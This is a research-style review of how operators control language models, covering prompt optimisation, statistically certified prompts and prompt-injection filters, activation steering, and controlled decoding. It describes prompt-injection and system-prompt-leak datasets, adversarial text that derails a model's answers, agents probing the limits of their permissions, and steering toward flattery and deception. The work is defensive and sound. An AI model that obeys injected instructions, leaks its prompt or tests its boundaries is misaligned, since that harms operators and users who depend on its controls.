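How GEPA chooses a parent, the prompt it will rewrite, has a large effect on its results. Suppose prompt A solves selection examples 1 and 2, prompt B solves only example 3, and prompt C solves only example 1. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example. That removes C, because A solves everything C does. GEPA then picks a parent at random, with A twice as likely as B because A has the best score on two examples and B on one. If it always rewrote A, the highest-scoring prompt overall, it would never build on whatever lets B solve example 3. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always rewriting the best prompt raised it by 6.1.

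The systems that Agrawal and colleagues optimised include one that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version is a full page long, with a purpose, lessons and examples. It includes advice to search for something the first document left out rather than rephrase the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the whole region, the second search should be about the region.

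Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while MIPROv2 raised it to 47.8. Retraining the model by reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per task, whereas GEPA used at most about 7,000. Retraining scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, 38 percent to 32. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the average was 53.0 for the original prompts, 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 65.2 for GEPA.

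Results from other groups are more mixed. *FAPO* (2026) reran GEPA and got scores that differed from the published ones by between −3.8 and +8.0 points. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested GEPA on seven small models that filter and route requests, and it did not produce the best prompt for any of them. On one maths task in *MAGE* (2026), a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 70 percent and beat every optimiser that rewrites prompts by reflection. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found, in 141 runs on eight models, that success depends on both the model and the optimiser.

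Studies also disagree about whether a prompt optimised for one model works on others. Agrawal and colleagues ran prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini and still gained 9 points. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 were rarely the best choice on other models, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handwritten prompts did better on both tests. An operator who changes models will probably need to optimise the prompt again.

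The average gain matters less to someone who wants to bound an error rate. A bigger problem is that the best of many prompts may have scored well by luck, as with the best of 20 filter settings. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) calculated how much the best of 36 prompts would gain by luck if none were really better than the original. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, luck alone would yield a gain of 2.7 points of accuracy on the worst-served group, and the best prompt gained only 1.9. On another dataset, the best gain was 2.7 times what luck would produce, so some improvements are real, but the raw gain alone doesn't show which ones.

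Optimisers also select prompts only by what the score measures, so they can break other requirements. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested three optimisers on tasks with unscored requirements, such as valid citations. On one question-answering task, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points and the net rate of newly broken citations rose by 11 to 42. Citations broke because the new prompts led the model to reason before giving its answer in the required format. With a limit of 200 tokens, 14 to 47 percent of responses ended before reaching an answer. An operator who checked only accuracy would have missed these failures, which disappeared when Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

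### How much the wording matters

Research from before 2025, on models that are now long out of date, reported that a prompt's wording could have very large effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that small changes in formatting moved the accuracy of Llama-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was only 6.4. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart.

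*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked four models questions in seven equivalent wordings and sampled five answers to each wording. Two answers were more likely to be one right and one wrong when they came from different wordings than when they came from the same wording. Repeating a test in one wording therefore overstates how reliable a system will be for customers who phrase things their own way. The four models, which included GPT-4o, were small or somewhat old.

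Much of the remaining sensitivity seems to concern the form of the answer, not the model's knowledge. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models using five prompt layouts. Sensitivity varied sharply between models, and a large part came from answers the scoring software could not read. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse, to search for harmless-looking additions that would lower a score. Adding facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76 to 10 percent. Most of the failed responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

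Rewording a prompt can also change how a model acts. In a pilot with 80 runs, *Read and Ignore* (2026) let AI agents explore a set of files and counted the turns in which they probed the limits of what they could do. For one model, two rewordings with the same meaning cut this from about three turns per run to almost none. By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 scenarios in which a model must choose whether to attend to a living being or an object first, and found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models.

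Wording sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all, and nobody can yet predict which. A certificate therefore covers only the exact prompt that was tested, and if staff tidy up a sentence afterwards, the new prompt is untested. The calibration questions also need to come from real customers, because 300 questions phrased by one employee would miss most of the variation in how customers ask.

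### What a prompt can reach

Rewording a prompt helps only if some wording produces the behaviour the operator wants. To study whether one does, *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from control theory, the branch of engineering for steering machines and processes. Both terms apply to outputs, which here are measured properties of the text, such as its length or a formality score. An output is reachable from a given opening of a conversation if some sequence of allowed inputs leads to it. A set of outputs is controllable if all of them are reachable from every opening.

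A single success proves that an output is reachable. A run of failures proves nothing with certainty, just as 300 clean tests do not prove a failure rate of zero. Cheng and colleagues therefore divide the scale into N bins, draw inputs at random, and disregard any bin that a random input reaches with probability below p. A bin above that level escapes m independent tries with probability at most (1 − p)^m, and the chance that any of the N bins does so is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives the required number of tries:

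m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

The theorem also requires at least N tries. For a formality score in ten bins, with p at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, m is 528. If none of the 528 texts lands in the most informal bin, the operator can be 95 percent confident that inputs of this kind reach that bin less than 1 percent of the time.

To test controllability, the method repeats this for k random openings and keeps only the bins reached from all of them. Suppose the operator requires a bin to be reachable from at least 90 percent of openings. A bin that doesn't meet this requirement is kept after k openings with probability below 0.9^k, so 57 openings are enough to keep the wrongly retained bins within a tolerance of 5 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error at this stage. All 57 individual estimates must also be right, so each needs a much smaller δ. With p at 1 percent, the method needs roughly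 64,000 conversations in total.

The theorem limits only one kind of mistake. The procedure can still leave out a controllable bin, although Cheng and colleagues write that it never does. A bin that 92 percent of openings can reach meets the requirement, but the chance that all 57 random openings can reach it is less than 1 percent. A bin may therefore be judged "not controllable" because of a few openings that can't reach it.

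In the main experiment, three small models had to write texts with a requested formality score. After each attempt, the researchers told the model its actual score and whether the text was too formal or too informal. With this feedback alone, none of the models could reach the full range of scores within five turns. Adding five worked examples to the first request let Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reach the full range, but not SmolLM3-3B. The examples helped Qwen and Gemma more than four rounds of feedback did, but helped SmolLM3 less. The models often overshot after a correction.

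A model that can reach the whole range of scores may still miss the one requested. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given one turn and no examples, missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, while choosing at random would miss by 0.33. Other tasks were much easier, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request. Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, because it varied with the model, the task and the form of the request. This is convincing for the models they tried, but control improved with size and all their language models were far smaller than the leading ones, so controllability may well be less fragile in those. The guarantee also holds only for the distributions of inputs and openings that the operator chose.

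### Choosing among 25 prompts

A model that can write politely may still be rude to one customer in ten, so an operator needs a bound on the error rate of the particular prompt it uses. Prompt Risk Control, by Zollo and colleagues, bounds the error rate of every prompt on a fixed list. In their example, an organisation wants 92.5 percent of its chatbot's answers to have a toxicity of no more than 0.05. It has written five system prompts and five worked examples, and each example contains a query and a helpful reply. Pairing every system prompt with every example gives 25 candidate prompts.

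The organisation first gathers queries like those it expects in use. It runs all 25 prompts on them, at the same temperature it will use later, and a classifier scores each answer for toxicity. For each prompt, the organisation computes an upper bound on the score that separates the most toxic 7.5 percent of answers from the rest. It drops every prompt whose bound is above 0.05 and picks the most helpful of those that remain. As in Learn then Test, it can use the same queries to make this choice.

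A Bonferroni correction gives each of the 25 bounds a failure probability of 0.2 percent. If the organisation only counts answers above the limit, a prompt needs 80 acceptable answers in a row to pass, compared with 39 if it were the only prompt tested.

Zollo and colleagues ran a version of this with 20 prompts, 3,500 queries and Flan-T5-XXL, a model from 2022. On separate test data, the prompt with the highest helpfulness score broke the toxicity limit, while the one chosen under the constraint stayed within it. The wording gives little sign of which is which. Both prompts call the model a helpful chatbot, but one mentions accurate information, wisdom and friendliness, and the other positivity, knowledge and kindness. With the prompt that mentions wisdom, the answer at the 92.5 percent mark was advice on sabotaging a roller coaster. The model refused the same request when given the other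 prompt.

The certificate is only as reliable as the toxicity classifier. If no prompt passes, the organisation has to improve the model or accept a higher risk. The method can also handle the problem Han and Kim found. An operator who needs both low toxicity and valid citations can bound the failure rate for each requirement on every prompt, dividing δ among 50 bounds instead of 25.

### Certifying the prompt of a filter

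A list of handwritten prompts may not contain a good one. Jawad and colleagues combine a prompt optimiser with the same kind of statistics, for filters that consist of a general-purpose language model and a system prompt. The model reads a request or an answer and replies with a single word to block or allow it. It gives no score to set a threshold on, so the operator can adjust only the prompt. The risk is the share of attacks the filter misses, and usefulness is the benign pass rate, the share of acceptable cases it lets through.

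The simpler method, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs GEPA on each, producing 20 different prompts. It uses the certification data only after all 20 prompts have been produced. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate, with δ divided by 20, and discards the prompts whose bound exceeds the target. It returns the remaining prompt with the highest benign pass rate, or nothing if none remain.

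Certification is much stricter when the certification data contains fewer attacks. With δ at 10 percent, certifying a missed-attack rate of at most 10 percent allows up to 67 misses among the 903 certification attacks in the largest dataset, or 7.4 percent. On a smaller dataset with 149 attacks, it allows only 5, or 3.4 percent. A prompt with a true missed-attack rate of 6 percent would usually pass on the larger dataset and fail on the smaller one.

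### Why a test set wears out

If none of the 20 prompts passes, using the results to write better ones and testing them on the same attacks would void the certificate. The Bonferroni correction works in CPS because all 20 prompts exist before anyone looks at the certification data. Once new prompts depend on that data, the correction has to cover every prompt that the rewriting could have produced.

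That number grows very quickly. If each test gives the exact number of misses among 903 attacks, there are 904 possible results, and each could lead to a different next prompt. After two tests there are more than 800,000 possible prompts, and after ten the number has 30 digits. Dividing δ by a number that large leaves each prompt a share too small to be useful. In practice, the rewriting would gradually fit the prompt to the quirks of those 903 attacks, and the prompt would do worse on new ones.

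CRISP, the second method of Jawad and colleagues, avoids this problem by limiting how much information about the certification data reaches the search. It uses Guess-and-Check, a procedure Rogers and colleagues developed for reusing a held-out set. For each new prompt, the program first computes an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If this guess is above the target, the program rejects the prompt without using the certification data. Otherwise it computes the corresponding bound from the certification data. If the guess is higher than that bound, the search receives only the guess, which depends on the training data alone, and confirmation that the check succeeded. If the guess is too low, the search receives a rounded estimate from the certification data, and the guarantee must account for this added disclosure.

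Each check uses part of the total allowed failure probability, δ. As long as every check succeeds, the search can follow only one path, so the only correction needed is for the number of checks. A failed check creates a branch for each value the rounded estimate could have taken, and all later checks become stricter to compensate. The allowance for each check shrinks even without failures. If δ is 10 percent, the first check may use 3.7 percentage points of it, and the eleventh, after ten successes, only 0.03. The search has to stop when no valid rounding is left. The certificate holds because the allowances, summed over every path the search might have taken, come to no more than δ.

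Each round of CRISP tries up to two rewrites. In one, a language model edits the most useful certified prompt so that it lets through as many as three acceptable cases it had blocked. In the other, the model edits the uncertified prompt with the fewest misses so that it catches as many as three attacks it had missed. All these cases come from the training data. The program uses the acceptable cases in the certification data only at the end, to pick the most useful certified prompt.

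### What the certified prompts achieved

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets. Two contain prompt injections, texts written to override a model's instructions. In BIPIA the injection is hidden in a document the model reads, and in Deepset it comes directly from the user. The other two datasets concern answers that leak a confidential system prompt or someone's private information. They set δ to 10 percent throughout. For the injection datasets, they used two judge models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, and targets of 10, 20 and 30 percent for missed attacks, which makes twelve settings. For leaks they used only gpt-5.4-mini and a target of 30 percent.

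Every certified prompt stayed within its target on separate test data. CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of the 12 injection settings, three of them at the 10 percent target, while CRISP found one in each of the 12. The results for BIPIA are below.

| Judge model | Target | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: benign pass rate | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
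| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | – | 1% | 78% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% | none certified | – | 14% | 85% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 17% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

Every search began with the same short prompt, with which gpt-4o-mini missed 60 percent of the attacks. GEPA, the best-known optimiser, reduced this to 33 percent when run without any constraint, still too high for all three targets. Another optimiser, ProTeGi, reached 19 percent, which meets the 20 percent target, but an operator would have had no guarantee of this beforehand.

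Stricter targets make a prompt less useful. CRISP's prompt for gpt-4o-mini let through 86 percent of harmless documents at the 30 percent target but only 58 percent at the 10 percent target. The stricter target does not fully explain that loss, because CPS certified a prompt for the same judge and target that let through 84 percent. CRISP's prompt missed only 2 percent of attacks when it was allowed to miss 10 percent, which suggests that CRISP is overcautious.

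In repeated trials on 50 random splits of BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini, CRISP also never exceeded the target missed-attack rate, though its certificate allows about one split in ten to do so. At a 20 percent target, it certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 splits, and the missed-attack rate averaged 9 percent. At a 30 percent target, it certified a prompt in all 50, and the rate averaged 15 percent.

A small training set makes the caution worse, because the guess must also be below the target. Deepset has only 58 attacks for training. At a 10 percent target, the allowances become so small that after four checks even a prompt with no misses would fail at the guessing stage, so extra rounds of search don't help. On BIPIA, a single rewrite was enough to get some prompt certified, and nearly all of the improvement came within ten rounds.

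CPS is the better starting point for an operator with many labelled attacks, because it is simpler and wastes less of δ. CRISP is worth the added complexity when CPS returns an empty set.

The targets are lax for a security filter, because a certified prompt may let through one attack in ten. Tightening the target to 1 percent would be hard with the available data. Under CPS, a prompt could then miss at most one of BIPIA's 903 certification attacks, but the best prompts in the table missed about one in a hundred on test data while blocking over a fifth of harmless cases. The certificate also covers only single requests that resemble the certification cases, not an attacker who keeps rewording a request until one version gets through. It no longer applies once the operator replaces the judge model.

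## How does activation steering work, and is it more reliable than prompting?

Activation steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas a prompt changes them through its text. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as caution corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

### From contrasting texts to a steering vector

The basic method compares texts that show a behaviour with texts that don't.

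1. Collect two sets of texts, for example cautious and reckless answers to dosing questions.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the text.
3. Average the results for the cautious texts and for the reckless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector, v.
4. When a customer asks a question, replace each activation h at that layer with h + s × v. The number s is the steering strength.

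The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as topic and language. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) generated 500 texts for each set and added v at every position in the prompt.

Suppose the layer held only two numbers per token instead of thousands. Three cautious texts give the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Three reckless texts give (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). Subtracting the reckless average from the cautious one gives the steering vector, (3, 1).

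A customer's question produces the activation (1, 2), and a strength of 1 moves it to (4, 3). Suppose also that the rest of the network scores only three possible first tokens. The score for "Ask", as in "Ask a pharmacist", is the first number. The score for "Take", as in "Take two tablets", is the second number. The score for "pharmacist" is twice the first number minus 10. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

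| Strength | Activation | "Ask" | "Take" | "pharmacist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| 1 | (4, 3) | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 2 | (7, 4) | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | (10, 5) | 50% | 0.3% | 50% |
| 4 | (13, 6) | 5% | 0% | 95% |

Steering works well up to a strength of about 2. Beyond that, the model starts its answers with "pharmacist", a word that is related to caution but doesn't work as the start of a sentence.

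Each unit of steering strength adds 3 to the score for "Ask", 1 to the score for "Take" and 6 to the score for "pharmacist". A token's probability rises only while its gain exceeds the average gain, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. That average starts at 1.5, so "Ask" becomes more probable at first. As the strength grows, probability moves to the tokens with the largest gains, which raises the average toward 6. The probability of "Ask" peaks at a strength of about 1.9, when the average reaches 3.

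### What happens when the strength is too high

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in a simplified model, where every concept is a separate set of tokens and the model has learned its training data perfectly. As steering strength increases, every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except for the few tokens with the largest or smallest gains. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, so there is a range of strengths in which the target tokens become more likely while the others become less likely. The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

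Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At small strengths, cross-entropy rises by about s²/2 times the variance of the gains, so halving the strength cuts the damage to a quarter. At very high strengths the damage levels off, because a transformer rescales its activations before computing the final scores. Once s × v is much larger than everything else, only the direction of v remains after rescaling, and the customer's question no longer affects the answer. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

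Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same shapes in eleven real language models, with some exceptions where punctuation marks dominated. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, and saw a similar pattern in complete answers. As steering strength increased, the behaviour typically became more pronounced and then less so, while coherence and relevance fell from the start. A larger separation between the positive and negative examples barely predicted better steering (the correlation was −0.05). An operator therefore can't judge a steering vector by inspecting it and has to test the outputs.

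### Better directions and better timing

A difference of means describes how two sets of texts differ, but it is computed without testing how the model behaves when v is added. Learned methods instead train the vector using the steered model's predictions, while keeping the model's weights fixed. One of them, RePS, trains on pairs of answers so that the steered model favours the answer that shows the behaviour.

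Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations using only a few features at a time from a very large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and many seem to match a recognisable concept. For example, an operator can look for a feature related to medical caution and add its direction to the model's activations.

AxBench, a widely used benchmark, compares such methods on 500 concepts. Its score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how clearly an answer expresses the concept, how fluent it is and whether it addresses the question. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists scores for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. Prompting scored 1.08, a vector trained with RePS 0.89, difference of means 0.32 and sparse-autoencoder features 0.19. The features came last even though AxBench took its concepts from descriptions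 of such features.

Heyman and Vandeputte then looked at what a prompt does to the activations. They had a model write answers under an instruction, ran the same answers through it without the instruction, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore lets the strength depend on the activation:

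h + s × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Training sets v, w and b. In one version, it does so by matching the steered activations to those that the prompt produced. When λ is 0, the token is not steered. The operator still adjusts only one setting, s. A-PSR, a version that steers at every layer, scored 1.12 on AxBench, slightly above prompting.

Steering can also stop early. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and the model continued the refusal without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, these short interventions often kept much of the control of full steering and did less damage to general ability.

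PID Steering borrows from the controllers that keep ovens and aircraft at a set value. When code corrects the activations at one layer, later layers may partly undo the correction. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, measure the difference r(k) that remains between the average desired and undesired activations at each layer k, and add

u(k) = K₁ r(k) + K₂ [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K₃ [r(k) − r(k−1)]

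The first term responds to the current difference. The second adds up earlier differences, so a small difference that persists leads to a growing correction. The third responds to how fast the difference is changing and limits overshoot. On 1,000 prompts likely to elicit toxic text, the method cut Llama 3 8B's share of toxic outputs from 5.8 to 0.7 percent. The closest competitor reached 1.2 percent, but the two methods' ranges across runs overlapped. The main toxicity tests did not include a prompt asking the model to be polite.

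Nguyen and colleagues also prove stability theorems about the average difference between two sets of activations as it passes through the layers. A small average difference does not limit how often individual answers are bad, so the theorems can't replace a bound on the error rate.

### How steering compares with prompting

On present evidence, prompting is usually the more reliable of the two, especially when the operator wants something specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval to test how much the specificity of the target matters. It has 72 targets at three levels. A broad target might be to sound enthusiastic, the next level prescribes a manner, such as celebratory emphasis, and the last prescribes exact wording, such as the word "hooray". A model graded each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour,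 for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which a single low grade pulls down sharply. The researchers tuned each steering strength on separate validation questions. The scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language style, were:

| Method | Broad target | Manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
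| No intervention | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

(In their discussion, Xu and colleagues give the fall for difference of means as 2.76 to 0.07, which doesn't quite match their detailed results.)

The three methods perform equally on broad targets, but difference of means does no better than the unsteered model at producing exact wording. A likely reason is that a constant push strengthens a general tendency at every token, while a phrase such as "hooray" has to appear once, in a suitable place. With a prompt, the model can determine where the phrase belongs. The pharmacy could reasonably steer toward a cautious tone, but it should not rely on difference of means to insert a legally required warning word for word.

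A score that covers only the target concept and fluency can miss other damage from steering. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built SteerScope, which compares 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted how clearly the answers expressed the target concept against the average of eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, knowledge and mathematics and changes in social bias and refusals. On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger average side effect. Learned methods generally did better than difference of means and similar methods that involve no training.

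That result depends on giving all eleven side effects equal weight. Some steering methods beat prompting on particular measures, so an operator who cares mostly about one measure might rank the methods differently. Weak steering sometimes improved a measure it was not aimed at. This is compatible with the theorem that steering always makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, since a model can get slightly worse on average and still improve on one test.

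Yang and colleagues also tested interventions built from English examples on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its overall benefit, A-PSR kept 92 percent and difference of means kept 46 percent. The target concept usually still appeared in the answers, but for 11 of the 13 methods reported, the answers lost more relevance than in English. A pharmacy that tested its steering only on English questions would miss this extra loss of relevance for customers who use other languages.

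### Where steering does as well or better

Steering allows finer control over the strength of a change than prompting does. The pharmacy can write "be careful" or "be extremely careful", but it can't ask for 20 percent more caution and expect to get it, whereas a steering strength can take any value. High values also have a stronger effect than a prompt. In SteerScope's English test on the smaller model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 points on a scale of 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. However, it also reduced the relevance of the answers by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Yang and colleagues regard the ability to produce stronger effects as the main reason to keep using steering.

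Steering also does well on general dispositions. Bas and Novak scored how strongly a model expressed each behaviour, from 0 to 100. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits and 71.3 on misaligned behaviours such as flattery and deception, while prompting the same model scored 87.9 and 69.4. But on public figures, steering scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but can't supply the facts and vocabulary needed to sound like Marie Curie. Steered answers were also less relevant, averaging 44 out of 100 across all behaviours against about 80 for prompting, which makes steering less attractive even where it expressed the behaviour more strongly.

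The results for PSR favour steering more strongly. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward evil, flattering or hallucinating personas, and compared the methods at strengths where the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The best PSR version scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 for trait expression, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. The first two differences are small. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the best PSR version followed 72 percent of formatting instructions and prompting followed 86 percent, partly because some instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector cannot convey.

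Combining steering with prompting gave the best results on formatting. Adding a single-layer PSR to a prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 73 to 90 percent on Phi-3-mini and from 62 to 86 percent on Mistral-7B. Coherence dropped by about two points on Phi-3-mini and six on Mistral-7B.

Steering may be most useful when an instruction conflicts with a model's habits. Zhu and Zhu asked models to solve mathematics problems and give the final answer either in a box or in plain text. The models had apparently learned to box their answers. Prompting worked well for the boxed format, while steering did better for plain text. Steering was also better at getting models to refuse harmful requests, and prompting worked well for sentiment and politeness.

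All these comparisons use open models, because researchers need access to the activations. Most have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest, tested by Zhu and Zhu, has 32 billion. The leading models are far more capable, so the results may not carry over to them. The AxBench scores suggest that size helps prompting more than steering. A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to less than 0.05 on the 9-billion-parameter one.

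### One fixed strength under stress

A company would normally choose a steering strength once and keep it, but most tests do not show what happens when later requests look different. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the strength on held-out data and keeps it fixed while changing the form of the questions. The changes include assigning the model a role, putting the question into a new template, and encoding it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. Every question is multiple choice, and the main measure is the average probability the model gives to the desired answer.

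On questions designed to detect hallucination, difference-of-means steering raised this probability from 0.59 to 0.78 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. At the same steering strength, the probability was 0.72 when the prompt used a new template, 0.67 when it assigned a role and 0.49 when it was in Base64. But prompt changes sometimes helped, as on refusal questions, where assigning a role raised one method's score for the larger Llama 2 model from 0.75 to 0.88.

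The benchmark also grades controllability, general ability and robustness (the worst result under stress) as pass or fail. Ding and colleagues report these grades for refusal, using two steering methods on each of four models. All eight combinations failed on controllability, four passed on general ability, and only one passed on robustness.

These harsh verdicts are weaker evidence against steering than they appear. The robustness measure divides the steered model's score under stress by its score on clean questions. If an old 7-billion-parameter model can't read Base64, its score will drop whether or not the steering still works. The benchmark also covers only four simple methods, without PSR or a prompting baseline, so the results do not show that a prompt would have held up better. They do show that a steering strength chosen on one kind of request can have quite different effects on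 another.

### Attaching a certificate to a strength

Some methods set the steering strength separately for each request. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) draw candidate strengths from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering vector, then compare how far each one shifts the model's scores. They call this step probabilistic calibration, but it only tunes the strength and does not bound how often the steered answers fail.

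An operator can get such a bound from Learn then Test, which works for any finite list of settings. The pharmacy first fixes the vector, the layer, the prompt and the temperature using other data. It then writes down a grid of strengths and runs each one on the same 300 calibration questions. The loss needs some care, because a model steered into gibberish never gives dosing advice. An answer should therefore count as a failure if it either gives personal dosing advice or is unusable. With invented counts, the results might be:

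| Strength | Dosing advice | Unusable answers | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

With the target risk and the failure probability both at 5 percent, a Bonferroni correction for eight strengths requires a p-value of at most 0.00625, which allows up to five failures in 300. Strengths 1.5 and 2.0 pass, so the pharmacy can use either.

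Fixed-sequence testing does a little better if it starts at a strength that is likely to pass. Testing from weakest to strongest would fail at the first step and certify nothing. If earlier data suggested that the best strength was around 1.5, staff could commit to the order 1.5, 2.0, 1.0, 2.5 and so on outward. Each strength needs a p-value of at most 0.05. The first three pass, with p-values of 0.0007, 0.0007 and 0.016, and testing stops at 2.5, where the p-value is 0.11. The pharmacy can now use a strength of 1.0, which disturbs the model less.

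The simpler rule of conformal risk control is not valid here, because increasing the steering strength can make answers worse. In the table, total failures climb from 4 to 80. The rule would choose the weakest strength with at most 14 failures, which is 1.0, but the guarantee does not cover that choice, even though it looks harmless. Replacing each loss with the worst loss at that strength or any higher one would not help, because every strength would then have at least 80 failures and none could meet the limit of 14.

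Cutting the grid off at 2.0 does not solve the problem, because the assumption applies to each question separately. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that a token's probability peaks at different strengths for different prompts, and Ding and colleagues mention methods whose effect oscillates as the strength increases, so some questions could get worse well before the total does.

The certificate covers only the strengths tested on the grid, so it does not cover a strength of 1.7, even though 1.7 lies between two certified values. A finer grid makes the test only slightly stricter, since going from 8 to 80 strengths lowers the number of failures allowed under the Bonferroni correction from five to three. The certificate also applies only to the vector, layer and token-selection rule that the pharmacy tested, so changing any of them requires a new test. With PSR, the rule that sets λ is fixed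 after training, and the operator can certify the remaining setting, s, in the same way.

The list of candidates can also include several prompts without steering, and prompts combined with steering at different strengths. The pharmacy can then compare prompting and steering on its own customers' questions, rather than relying on benchmarks of other people's models, and pick the most useful candidate that passes.

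## Can generation be redirected token by token without altering answers that were already safe?

A new prompt or a steering vector affects every answer, including those that were already safe. If the pharmacy's assistant gives improper dosing advice in one answer out of twenty, changing the other nineteen brings no safety benefit and may make them less helpful. The operator could instead change how each token is sampled only when an answer seems likely to become unsafe, which requires a way to score unfinished text.

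### Scoring an unfinished answer

The usual score is a value function. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the expected score of the finished answer if the unmodified model writes the rest. When the judge only separates safe answers from unsafe ones, the value V is the probability that the finished answer will be safe. If V is 0.2 after the word "Take", about 200 of every 1,000 answers the model might write from there would be safe. Once the answer is complete, V is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not.

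Computing V exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, so developers train a classifier to estimate it. The model writes thousands of answers, a judge labels each finished one, and every partial version of an answer gets the label of the whole. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used such classifiers to make GPT-2 write verse. One line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable, but "clear" was already a plausible next word after seven. With the classifier's help, the model wrote "pretty clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

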